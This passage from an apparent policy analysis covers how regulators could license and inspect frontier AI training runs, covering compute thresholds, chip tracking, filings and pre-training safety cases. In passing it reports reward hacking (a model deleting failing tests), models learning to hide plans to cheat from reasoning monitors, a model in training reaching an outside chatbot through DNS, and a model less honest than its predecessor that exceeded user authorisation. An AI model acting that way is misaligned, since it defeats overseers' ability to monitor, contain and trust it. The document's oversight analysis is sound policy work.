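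**A small model trained on a larger one's outputs.** Suppose Halden's 500-billion-parameter model generates 5 trillion tokens of worked solutions, and Halden trains a 20-billion-parameter model on them. Generating the solutions takes 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the training takes 6 × 10²³. The total is just over half of the EU's threshold, yet the small model may gain much of the larger one's skill at those problems. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to OpenAI's o1-mini, which beat many larger models at coding and mathematics although it almost certainly used less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

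A law could count the large model's training compute toward the small model's total, or require a filing whenever a developer trains on a covered model's outputs. Either rule would also cover many harmless products, because companies often make small models this way just because they are cheaper to run.

A model can often do better if it runs with more compute at the time of use, by reasoning for longer or making many attempts at a problem. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, gives the hypothetical example of an ability that might need 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass, but only 10²⁴ in one that works this way. Ansari finds that the EU's AI Act, Biden's executive order and Britain's voluntary approach all leave a gap here, because they set their thresholds without regard to compute at the time of use.

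A better training threshold can't fix this, because a company decides after training how much compute its model may use per answer, and can change that limit on any day. Ansari still regards training compute as a useful first screen. A regulator could ask how much compute a developer expects to allow per answer and test checkpoints at that level, but it would also need powers over the finished model.

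Some future models may keep learning while people use them. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if every operation counted as training, the threshold would soon cover almost any popular model. The law could instead count from the last version the regulator reviewed and require a new filing after, for example, each further 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The number would be arbitrary, but the developer would know when it had to stop and file.

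### How efficiency gains wear down a fixed number

Researchers keep finding better architectures, data and training methods that achieve the same result with less compute. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, a result that took 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two. About five weeks later, the compute needed falls below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

The rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Over two years, the compute needed to match a result that first took 10²⁶ FLOP would fall to about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the slow end of that range and about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the fast end.

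| Time for the compute needed to halve | Gain per year | Cost of the same result two years later |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

A single rate may also mislead. Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), found that much of the gain over the same years came from changes that help large models far more than small ones, so small models had improved more slowly than the average rate. Both estimates stop in 2023, before reinforcement learning took a large share of training compute, so lawmakers shouldn't assume that either describes the next few years.

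People disagree about whether the compute threshold should rise or fall over time. Belfield wants it to rise so that it covers only frontier systems, and argues that this would keep the burden light because only a few companies can train them, and only once or twice a year. Koopmanschap and Barten, in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how to enforce international AI agreements, expect that the threshold will have to fall because a given dangerous ability will need less compute each year.

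The disagreement comes from different aims. A rising threshold suits a regulator that wants to examine new abilities when the first company is about to reach them. If the regulator instead wants to prevent most people from getting a known ability, a falling threshold suits it better, but that threshold would cover more developers every year. Training licences are much easier to run when the aim is to examine new abilities, because the number of applications stays small.

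Erben and colleagues propose that regulators and expert groups review the threshold regularly. Reviews would help with either aim, but they can't produce an exactly right number. As *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out, most risks vary continuously while a threshold draws a sharp line, so lawmakers have to compromise between what worries them and what they can measure.

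### Triggers other than compute

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI with banking and insurance, where products change quickly and one failure in a firm's procedures can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. A company's budget changes more slowly than its training methods, and lawmakers without a technical background can understand it. Company-wide rules can also address dangers unrelated to a model's size, such as poor vetting of staff or the theft of research secrets.

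This trigger fits a developer licence well, but it doesn't determine which of a company's runs must wait. A large developer trains many small experimental models, and delaying all of them would stop its research. The law would need a second test to identify the runs to delay.

A spending trigger could also miss a company that spends relatively little beyond its main training run. Halden's pre-training costs about $135 million. If that were 9.6% of its yearly spending on research compute, the share Denain and Wu estimated for OpenAI, Halden would spend about $1.4 billion and the law would cover it. If it were 22.6%, MiniMax's share, Halden would spend only about $600 million, and the law might not cover it unless salaries and other costs raised its total spending above the threshold.

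Lawmakers could apply the spending test to the run itself, as SB 1047 did in part with its $100 million threshold. A dollar threshold would partly keep up with the industry's growing use of computation, since cheaper chips let a developer do more computation for the same money. But coverage would also depend on chip rental prices. Halden's pre-training would be covered at $2 per chip-hour, but at $1.40 it would cost about $94 million and fall below the threshold. A company that owns its chips pays no rent, so officials would have to decide what hourly price to use.

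The measured ability of a developer's previous model is a more direct sign of danger. If that model could already carry out serious cyberattacks, the law could require a review before the company trained a larger one. The evidence would exist before the new run, but the test would miss a company's first model and any later model that went from below the threshold to well above it in a single run. Ball and Ramakrishnan also worry that developers would avoid looking for dangerous abilities if finding them brought regulation. That would be especially harmful because the public relies on developers for much of what it knows about their models. Independent testing would reduce this problem if the testers could choose what to test for.

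The type of training could matter more than its size. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the European Commission could designate ESM3, a biology model, as posing systemic risk even though it was trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, because the AI Act allows a decision based on ability and other criteria. Biden's order covered such models by setting a much lower threshold for training on biological data. Shavit suggests combining criteria, for example by capping performance on specified benchmarks for models that have had more than a certain amount of reinforcement learning on code.

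A trigger based on the type of training depends on lawmakers foreseeing which training is dangerous and on developers describing their data honestly. General-purpose models also train on a little of almost everything. Such a trigger therefore works best as an addition to a compute threshold. A law could use company spending to decide who must keep records, then use compute and the type of training to decide which runs need review. That would close several of the gaps, but developers would have more rules to follow.

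### Reports from cloud providers and chip owners

If a developer fails to report a covered run, by mistake or on purpose, the companies that supply its chips could reveal the omission. Ansari describes proposals by Egan and Heim for "know your customer" rules, under which cloud providers would check who was renting large amounts of AI compute, much as banks check who opens an account. A provider knows who is paying, how many chips they use together and for how long. This information is enough to estimate the size of a run by the hardware method without looking at the customer's data or model.

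A customer might split a training run across several providers, so the regulator would have to combine their reports to see the whole run. Some large developers also own their data centres, so no outside provider would report on them.

A register of chip owners would cover those developers too. New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory those chips need, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Belfield suggests using this bottleneck as an incentive, with the latest chips sold only to developers that accept oversight.

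Chips that companies have already bought are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from the research institute Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Another 1.1 million went to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres accounts for only 15% of the chips, although Epoch AI looked only for the largest and most visible sites.

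### Finding a data centre that nobody declared

A large data centre is easy to detect because of the heat it produces. For each size of data centre, the table shows what an observer could see, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, and how long Halden's pre-training would take. Sizes are in chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100, and the times again assume that the chips run at a quarter of their top speed.

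| Chips | Power | What an observer could see | Time for 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 megawatts | A very large site with heavy cooling | 4 weeks |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling equipment unusual for a building of its size | 9 months |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling like that of a hospital or hotel | Nearly 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Little that stands out | About 77 years |

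The researcher Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every one above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a small number, and they acknowledge that their 10,000-chip limit rests on this one analysis. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the limit assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten say that observers can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

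Officials would need more than electricity records to tell which site was training a model. A utility can see a steady load of 10 megawatts, but cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills also draw power around the clock.

The sites that are hardest to find are currently too slow for frontier training, but efficiency gains could change that. If the compute needed for a given result falls threefold a year, then after two years 1,000 chips could match the result of Halden's pre-training in about ten months. A government that wanted to control a particular ability would then have to search for much smaller sites. It could keep looking for large sites if it cared only about the largest runs.

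Whistleblowers can reveal things that satellites can't. Engineers may know that their company has left reinforcement learning out of its estimate or described one run as several, even when the data centre is on every official list. Of the eight proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, five include protection for whistleblowers and seven include on-site inspectors. However, a small hidden site has fewer employees who could report it.

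### Shavit's scheme for inspecting chips

An inspector visiting a data centre can count the chips but can't see what they are computing. Shavit notes that training a harmful model takes the same hardware as training a useful one. He proposes a scheme that would let a government check how a developer had used its chips without reading the developer's confidential data.

Suppose a law requires a licence for training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and officials want to know whether Halden has secretly done its 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP run on half of its 100,000 chips. Under the scheme, a register tracks each chip from the factory to its owner, so officials know which chips Halden has. Firmware (built-in control software) on each chip interrupts it at random moments and copies part of its memory. During training, that part contains some of the model's parameters.

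The chip keeps a hash of the copy, a short code computed from the data. Nobody can work out the parameters from the code, but anyone who later receives the parameters can check that they match the code. Because the interruptions are random, Halden can't load harmless data just before one.

Halden must also keep a transcript of each training run, with its settings, the data in the order they were used, and regular checkpoints. It gives officials hashes of these records so that it can't change them later without detection.

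Officials then choose some of Halden's chips at random and examine them at the data centre or a neutral site. They check the serial numbers, look for tampering and read the stored hashes. Halden must supply a transcript that explains each hash. If it refuses, officials can treat the refusal as a sign of guilt, as they would in a financial audit.

To check a transcript, inspectors pick a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and repeat only the training between them, because repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original. They do this on a sealed-off group of computers that both sides trust. Each result should closely match the later checkpoint in the pair, but not exactly, because the hardware introduces small numerical differences. If the transcript is genuine, officials can use it to check the amount of compute and the type of data, and to test the resulting model.

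The number of chips to inspect follows from probability. In the simplest case of Shavit's formula, q is the share of the owner's chips that took part in the run and r is the chance that such a chip stored a hash during the inspection period. The chance that s random inspections all miss the run is (1 − qr)ˢ. To find it with probability p, officials need

s ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − qr).

Shavit assumes that each chip stores a hash about once every ten days, which makes r about 0.95 over 30 days. Halden used half its chips, so q is 0.5, and inspecting four chips gives officials a 92% chance of finding the run. If Halden had used only 1,000 of its 100,000 chips, they would need to inspect about 240 for a 90% chance.

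A hash is evidence of a violation only if the chip stored it after the run passed the legal limit. Shavit therefore designs the inspections to catch runs of at least twice the limit. Officials who want to catch a run before it breaks the law can set the inspection threshold below the legal limit and inspect continuously. That would suit a regulator with the power to stop a run.

Shavit also estimated that a worldwide system would need about 232,000 chip inspections a year to find a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its end. This assumes 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, the system would need 232 inspectors; the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million chips, about twice as many as Shavit assumed, which would roughly double the work if the chips were equally fast.

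### Whether the scheme could be built

Shavit presented the scheme as a set of problems to solve, and several remain open. Many chips already in use lack the necessary security features. Companies use the same chips for work such as climate modelling, and he found no simple way to distinguish that work from training, so some chips would need exemptions. An owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its protections, so the scheme relies on physical inspection as well as firmware. Other researchers have fooled early methods of checking transcripts.

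One defence against false transcripts is to make the developer commit to its training data before the run. In reinforcement learning, the model produces much of that data during the run, so the developer can't list it all in advance. Shavit saw no obvious solution to this problem, which has become more important since 2023.

Later work has made progress on parts of the scheme. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates logging parameters on chips as moderately feasible within one to five years and describes it as worth attempting with existing chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains why inspectors must do more than repeat parts of a run. They must also make sure that nobody could have produced the same records without doing the declared training. The paper proposes limiting the form of the data and code to make such forgery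 harder.

*SciCheck* (2026) offers a way to reduce the storage that these checks require, which matters for frontier models because each checkpoint may take up terabytes. The developer divides its run into short segments and publishes a hash of each batch of checkpoints. A random draw then decides which segments the inspector will repeat. Because the draw comes after the hash is published, the developer can't prepare those segments specially. The developer keeps the chosen segments and deletes the rest.

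Other methods rely more on secure records. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a procedure that checks whether a known program signed the training record, whether the final model is the one recorded, and whether each update starts where the previous one ended. *OVIG* (2026) warns that secure hardware still has weaknesses. It also finds that cryptographic proofs, which could confirm a computation without revealing the data, still require too much computation for routine use on large models. Its own method compares the changes training makes to the parameters and allows for harmless numerical differences.

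All these methods can help show that a declared run took place as the developer described it, but not that the developer had no other run on chips unknown to officials. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of enforcement to fail as the compute needed for dangerous models falls.

A national regulator could begin with much simpler tools. Halden's run needs 50,000 chips, about 50 megawatts of power and a large staff, so the company would struggle to hide it but could easily misdescribe it. Checking cloud bills, a chip register and training logs would expose many false descriptions, and protected whistleblowers could reveal others. Random chip inspections would matter most when officials had to deal with a foreign government, or with a developer willing to tamper with its hardware.

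## What a developer would have to file

A regulator reviewing a covered run needs to know what the developer plans to do. No law yet says what an application to train a model must contain, and the safety documents that companies write under present laws mostly concern models already in use. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models regulated by California and the EU, but its risk processes apply to models the company has deployed externally, and only in some cases to those it uses internally.

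The table lists ten items that a filing could contain, based on researchers' proposals and OpenAI's guidelines. The last column shows what Halden would file after fixing the two faults in its plan. The test scores and staff numbers are invented.

| Item | Question it answers | Halden's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Size and schedule | Is the run covered, and when must testers be ready? | 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pre-training over eight weeks, then 5 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning |
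| Architecture | Do the compute figures add up, and can people read the model's reasoning? | 500 billion parameters, all active, with reasoning in ordinary text |
| Data sources | What dangerous knowledge could the model acquire, and could someone have tampered with the data? | 20 trillion tokens of web text, code and papers, with no virus genomes |
| Reinforcement-learning tasks and rewards | What behaviour will training encourage? | Software and office tasks, each with its scoring program |
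| Tools and network access | What could the model reach during training? | A sealed-off computer for each task and no internet |
| Tests of the previous model | How close was it to a dangerous ability? | It completed 3 of 20 hacking exercises |
| Forecast abilities | Could the new model cross a danger threshold? | It should complete 6 to 10 of the 20 |
| Security of the weights | Who could steal a checkpoint? | 40 staff have access, and no contractors |
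| Monitoring and testing | Would anyone notice a problem? | A monitor checks all tool use, and outsiders test a checkpoint halfway through pre-training |
| Stop conditions | What would make Halden stop, and who decides? | More than 12 exercises completed, or an order from the head of security |

### What officials would look for

Officials can check some entries against each other. If Halden's data list came to 30 trillion tokens, for example, the 6ND formula would give 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 6 × 10²⁵, and officials could ask which figure was wrong. The forecast is harder to check this way, because nobody can calculate a score on hacking exercises from a FLOP count.

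The data entry should also name any earlier models that generated training data or graded the new model's work, since a fault in one of them could spread to the new model. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI's training guidelines recommend that developers be able to trace every such use of a model that turns out to be misaligned (acting against its developer's intentions).

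Officials would learn little about the reinforcement learning from a list of subjects. Suppose Halden asks the model to repair a program until no test fails, and the model deletes the tests. If the scoring program counts only failed tests, it will reward the deletion, and training will make similar tricks more likely. Researchers call this reward hacking. Officials would need to see sample tasks and the scoring code to find such flaws.

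OpenAI recommends that both AI agents and people review the tasks, and that the scoring penalise attempts to cheat, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. It also recommends hiding the model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders. If graders punished a model for writing down a plan to cheat, it might learn to cheat without writing the plan down, and a monitor that reads its reasoning would then see no warning.

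Halden's entry of "no internet" would also need more detail. In September 2026 an OpenAI model in training contacted an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. The company's restrictions had left that route open. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) concludes that frontier training should have no live internet access. It also describes teams of the company's strongest models trying to break out of its sealed-off systems. A useful filing would list every service the model can reach, including stored copies of web pages, and the results of any such breakout attempts.

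A regulator could ask for the response times of a developer's monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert suggests that a critical security boundary has been violated, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the inference compute (the compute used to run models) that it covers.

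METR found that companies' safety policies already contain conditions for halting development, but these apply when the developer's safeguards are "insufficient", which leaves much to the developer's judgement. Halden's limit of 12 exercises is cruder, but an official can tell whether Halden has exceeded it. Halden should also show that it can stop quickly. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian news report, describes an OpenAI system that cuts off a model within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If that system fails, frontier research models can't generate anything until it works again.

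### What to tell the public and what to tell governments

At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models, including "before and during training" as appropriate. They also promised to be open with the public, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit, and to share more with trusted bodies such as their home governments. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) works out what those promises could mean before a run starts.

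He lists eight kinds of information: dates, compute, training data, expected capabilities, monitoring plans, computing clusters, security measures, and who will test the model, including the time and resources they will have. Governments could use advance notice to prepare their cyber defences, and testing institutes could keep staff free for when training ends. The public could later compare what a company promised with what it did.

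Belfield sees the least reason for secrecy about the testers, because companies usually name them after training. He would also have companies explain publicly how they will monitor a run, as long as this doesn't expose weaknesses to hackers. A company could tell the public whether its security is good enough to meet its commitments, and give the details only to its government. Those details could include its place on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. A public list of each company's gaps would have helped criminal gangs and disloyal staff in 2024, when Belfield wrote that no company had reached the third level, at which it could probably thwart them.

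A cluster's location might help an attacker, so Belfield would let a company disclose it to governments alone when that risk is real. He doubts that secrecy will work for long, because the largest sites are increasingly obvious and their power supply is often visible in satellite images.

He doesn't settle who should see the dates, compute, data and expected capabilities. Rivals could use these details to infer a model's costs, performance and release date, but schools and job centres could use them to prepare. Data is especially contentious because companies pay for exclusive sources, and critics suspect some companies of hiding copyrighted material. A law would have to specify who can see each item. One reasonable compromise would be to publish a rough size and calendar quarter before training, and the full figures after release.

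Belfield notes that companies already hold all eight kinds of information on his list, but the list omits reinforcement-learning tasks and the model's access to tools and networks. After the incidents of 2026, a regulator would probably want those details most, and preparing them for an outsider would take more work than reporting a start date.

### A safety case for a model that does not exist

A safety case is an argument that the run is safe, which ten separate entries don't provide. It states a claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Regulators already require safety cases for nuclear plants. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines them as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies them to decisions about whether to develop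 a system, including whether to train or fine-tune it.

Before a release, a developer can test the finished model with its safeguards on, which it can't do before training. But a case for training is easier to make in one respect, because the developer doesn't have to show that the public could use the model safely, only that making it in a particular place and under particular controls is acceptably safe until the next review. OpenAI describes a similar division in its own work, saying it relies more on isolation and monitoring during training because it is less certain at that stage how the model will behave.

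Halden's main claim could be that its run is very unlikely to cause serious harm before the company decides whether its staff may use the model. It might support this with four sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model will complete at most 10 of the 20 hacking exercises. | Scores of the previous model and several small ones | The ability could improve faster than the trend. |
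| The model can't reach anything outside the training cluster. | The previous model spent two weeks trying to get out and failed. | The new model could find a route that the old one missed. |
| Nobody can steal a checkpoint. | Hired specialists tried to break in and failed. | An employee could help a thief. |
| If the model misbehaves, Halden will notice and stop it in time. | The monitor caught 196 of 200 planted violations, and staff halted a practice run within a minute. | The new model could misbehave in ways that nobody planted. |

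The weakest part of the argument is the inference from old models to the new one, on which every sub-claim except the third depends. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that during limited internal use of a finished model trained for long tasks, the company saw new kinds of failure that its existing pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from what it had learned. Halden's evidence would be weaker still, because it would come from tests of a different model.

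The sub-claims can also fail together. Suppose harm requires a wrong forecast, an escape and a missed alert, and Halden puts the chance of each at 10%. If the three were independent, the chance of all of them would be 0.1%. But a model that is unexpectedly good at hacking is more likely to escape and to avoid detection. If a wrong forecast raised the chances of an escape and a missed alert to 50% each, the chance of all three would be 10% × 50% × 50%, or 2.5%, which is 25 times as high. A reviewer should therefore ask how well the isolation and monitoring would work if the forecast were wrong.

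Halden could file a short safety case before pre-training and a fuller one before reinforcement learning. During pre-training the model only predicts text and has no tools, so the main danger is theft and the third sub-claim matters most. The other three matter more once reinforcement learning gives the model computers to act on. By then Halden has a base model, which it can briefly fine-tune and use to test the barriers meant to contain it. OpenAI's guidelines recommend a similar test, using checkpoints from the frontier run after a safety analysis.

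*AI Regulation*, Avin's blueprint for national rules, also divides the work into stages. A developer with permission to train a high-risk model would first train a small version and have outsiders evaluate it. As it trained larger versions, it would submit checkpoints for evaluation and log them with the regulator. Before training the model for particular tasks, it would have an outside auditor examine the training plan. If the model showed unexpected dangerous behaviour at any stage, the developer would stop and report it.

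### OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI endorsed safety cases for training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that "structured safety documentation should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". The company had paused training of its most capable models days earlier, after an incident with an outside chatbot.

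The guidelines cover how to train the model to behave as intended, how to contain it and how to monitor it. The approval procedure is of more interest to a regulator, and *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by Bu (卜) for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes it. Someone from another team looks for holes in the safety case, independently estimates the risk, and writes up both in a dissent, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check whether the case is valid. A run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

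OpenAI has since put at least some of this into practice. It resumed training on 1 October with its models cut off from the internet, and The Insider reported in November that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. A regulator could start by asking for these safety cases, so OpenAI would not have to write new documents. The regulator would also see the dissent, which may be more informative than the safety cases.

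The Indian Express notes that the guidelines leave out pre-training and deployment. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. In September it was still working on a framework to codify the practices. It didn't specify who should require the documentation, and the leaders who can veto a run all work for the company. An outside regulator would have to decide how much risk is acceptable, which is harder than deciding what a developer should file.

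The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks the guidelines would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of existing practice if it fully carried them out. But he worries about any safety case that lists risks one at a time, presumably because a very capable model could do something that nobody listed. He would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, and would count a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. Blocked attempts would be easy to add to a filing. If Halden's previous model had tried to escape 50 times and failed, officials should hear about all 50 attempts.

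### Trade secrets and theft from the regulator

A rival could use a complete filing to copy the data mixture and reward design, and a thief could use it to study the security plan. A regulator that held every frontier developer's filings might be a better target than any single developer. Developers could reasonably object to tightening their own security and then sending the details to a government office with weaker protection.

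The regulator can reduce this danger by keeping less of the developer's material. It doesn't need a copy of the weights, and its staff could read the scoring code and network plans on the developer's premises. Halden could give officials a hash of each document, as in Shavit's scheme. The regulator would then hold the forecasts, the safety case and the stop conditions, which are sensitive but much less useful for copying or stealing a model.

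OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026 show that a developer can grant such access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors can see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems as their work requires, and that METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the published terms of another assessor, Apollo Research. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

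The terms also restrict what Apollo can publish from conversations with employees. Apollo needs a formal attestation from OpenAI for any finding it can't establish independently, though it can tell readers if OpenAI refuses. A regulator shouldn't accept that condition, because employees may know about faults that the company won't confirm. Mowshowitz also points out that the access is less than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, when he agreed to match Anthropic's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

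The FDA generally won't disclose even that an application for a drug trial exists unless the sponsor has made it public. If an AI regulator were this secretive, outsiders could not tell whether it was reviewing plans carefully or approving everything. The health department's reviews of pathogen research have this problem. The regulator could publish a summary of each decision after the model's release, when the dates and expected abilities have lost most of their commercial value, but the security details would have to stay secret for longer.

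### When the plan changes

A law also has to specify which changes to a plan need a new filing. One option is to base the requirement on changes in compute. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had a similar rule for testing. According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, OpenAI was to test for dangerous capabilities at least every time effective training compute (computation adjusted for improvements in training methods) doubled.

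A doubling rule is simple, but it would miss an important stage of Halden's run, reinforcement learning, when the model could gain tools and new skills. If Halden filed an update at 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and at each doubling, it would file again at 3 × 10²⁵ and at 6 × 10²⁵, when pre-training ends. The next update would be due at 1.2 × 10²⁶, but reinforcement learning brings the total only to 1.1 × 10²⁶.

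A better test is whether a change undermines the evidence for one of the sub-claims in Halden's safety case. If it does, Halden should file again before making the change. Halden would normally just log a new learning rate or a fresh batch of web text. Adding virus genomes to the data would need a new filing because Halden's forecasts assumed there were none. Connecting the model to the internet would also need one, as would an increase in compute that took the run beyond the range of the forecast.

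Halden would initially decide whether a change was minor, and it would have a reason to classify most changes that way. To limit this, the law could require Halden to log every change when it happens and let officials inspect a sample. Officials could also penalise Halden for plainly misclassifying a change. Some disputes would remain, since many small changes to the training tasks can add up to a large one.

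A developer shouldn't have to wait to make a training run safer. In American drug trials, a sponsor must normally file an amendment before making a change that significantly affects participants' safety, but it can remove an immediate hazard at once and tell the FDA afterwards. Halden could likewise cut off a suspicious network connection as soon as it found one.

A safety case can also fail when the plan has not changed. If someone discovers a flaw in the software that isolates the model, Halden's second sub-claim loses its support. Bu reports that OpenAI's guidelines require a plan for pausing every affected run when a new problem could invalidate the safety case. A regulator could adopt the same rule and also require the developer to give notice of the pause and file a revised case before training resumes.

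Developers also reuse base models. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been less honest about its actions than its predecessor and had gone beyond what users authorised. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company hoped to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning. A developer reusing a base model in this way could keep the pre-training part of its filing, but it should submit new tasks, rewards and forecasts, and explain why the next run would not produce the same behaviour.

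## Whether danger can be judged before a model exists

A review before training is useful only if officials can tell a dangerous plan from a safe one without a model to test. For Halden's plan, they would have to separately judge the model's ability (whether it could carry out a serious cyberattack), its behaviour (whether it would attack a system without being asked) and the training set-up (whether the run itself could do harm, because of what the model can reach or what its rewards encourage). A plan contains good evidence about the set-up, some evidence about ability and very little about behaviour.

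### Average error and particular skills

Forecasts of ability start from scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to small training runs to predict a larger one. They work best for loss, the model's average error in guessing the next token. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. A loss of 1.39 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about one in four.

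OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known forecast of this kind. The company fitted the curve

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

where L is the final loss, C is the training compute, and a, b and c are constants estimated from small models. Because b is negative, the loss falls as compute grows, towards a floor c that no amount of compute removes. OpenAI used models with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and predicted its final loss accurately, shortly after the run began and without looking at partial results. A model that small would cost Halden about $13,500.

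A regulator cares more about what a model can do than about its loss. OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve the programming problems in the HumanEval test, using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for most of the others, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest. The method works only if every small model solves a problem at least once in many attempts, because otherwise there is no success rate to extrapolate. It therefore can't predict abilities that no small model has shown, which are the ones likely to worry a regulator most.

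Steady improvement in loss can also produce sudden improvement in a skill. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Suppose a model has the same chance of getting each step right, and one mistake ruins the attack. If it gets 80% of steps right, it will complete the attack less than once in a thousand attempts. Its success rate rises to 3% if it gets 90% of steps right, 19% at 95%, and 72% at 99%. Real models can often retry a failed step, so the rise would be less steep, but someone who recorded only complete attacks would still see almost none until the model got most steps right.

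### The dispute over sudden abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and collects dozens of examples. Versions of GPT-3 scored near zero on a test of simple arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, then improved sharply. On another test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example. Its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM later beat chance with a similar design and about eight times the compute, so GPT-3 was probably just too small.

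Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that most of these jumps came from how the tests were scored. More than 92% of the claimed cases in one large collection of tests used one of two all-or-nothing scores, which give no credit for a nearly correct answer. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong digits instead, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, they found that even the small models did better than chance.

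If they are right, officials could get earlier warning by scoring partial progress, as AISI does when it counts the steps a model completes in its simulated attack. But a smoothly improving score isn't yet enough to forecast when a model will succeed at the full task. Wei and colleagues had already found that loss on several of these tasks improved while accuracy stayed near chance, and they could not predict from this when accuracy would rise.

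Better scoring also doesn't remove every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested partly trained models on exam questions with two continuous scores, and found that performance still began to improve only after loss fell below a certain level. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) concludes that the choice of score explains some of the reported jumps but not all.

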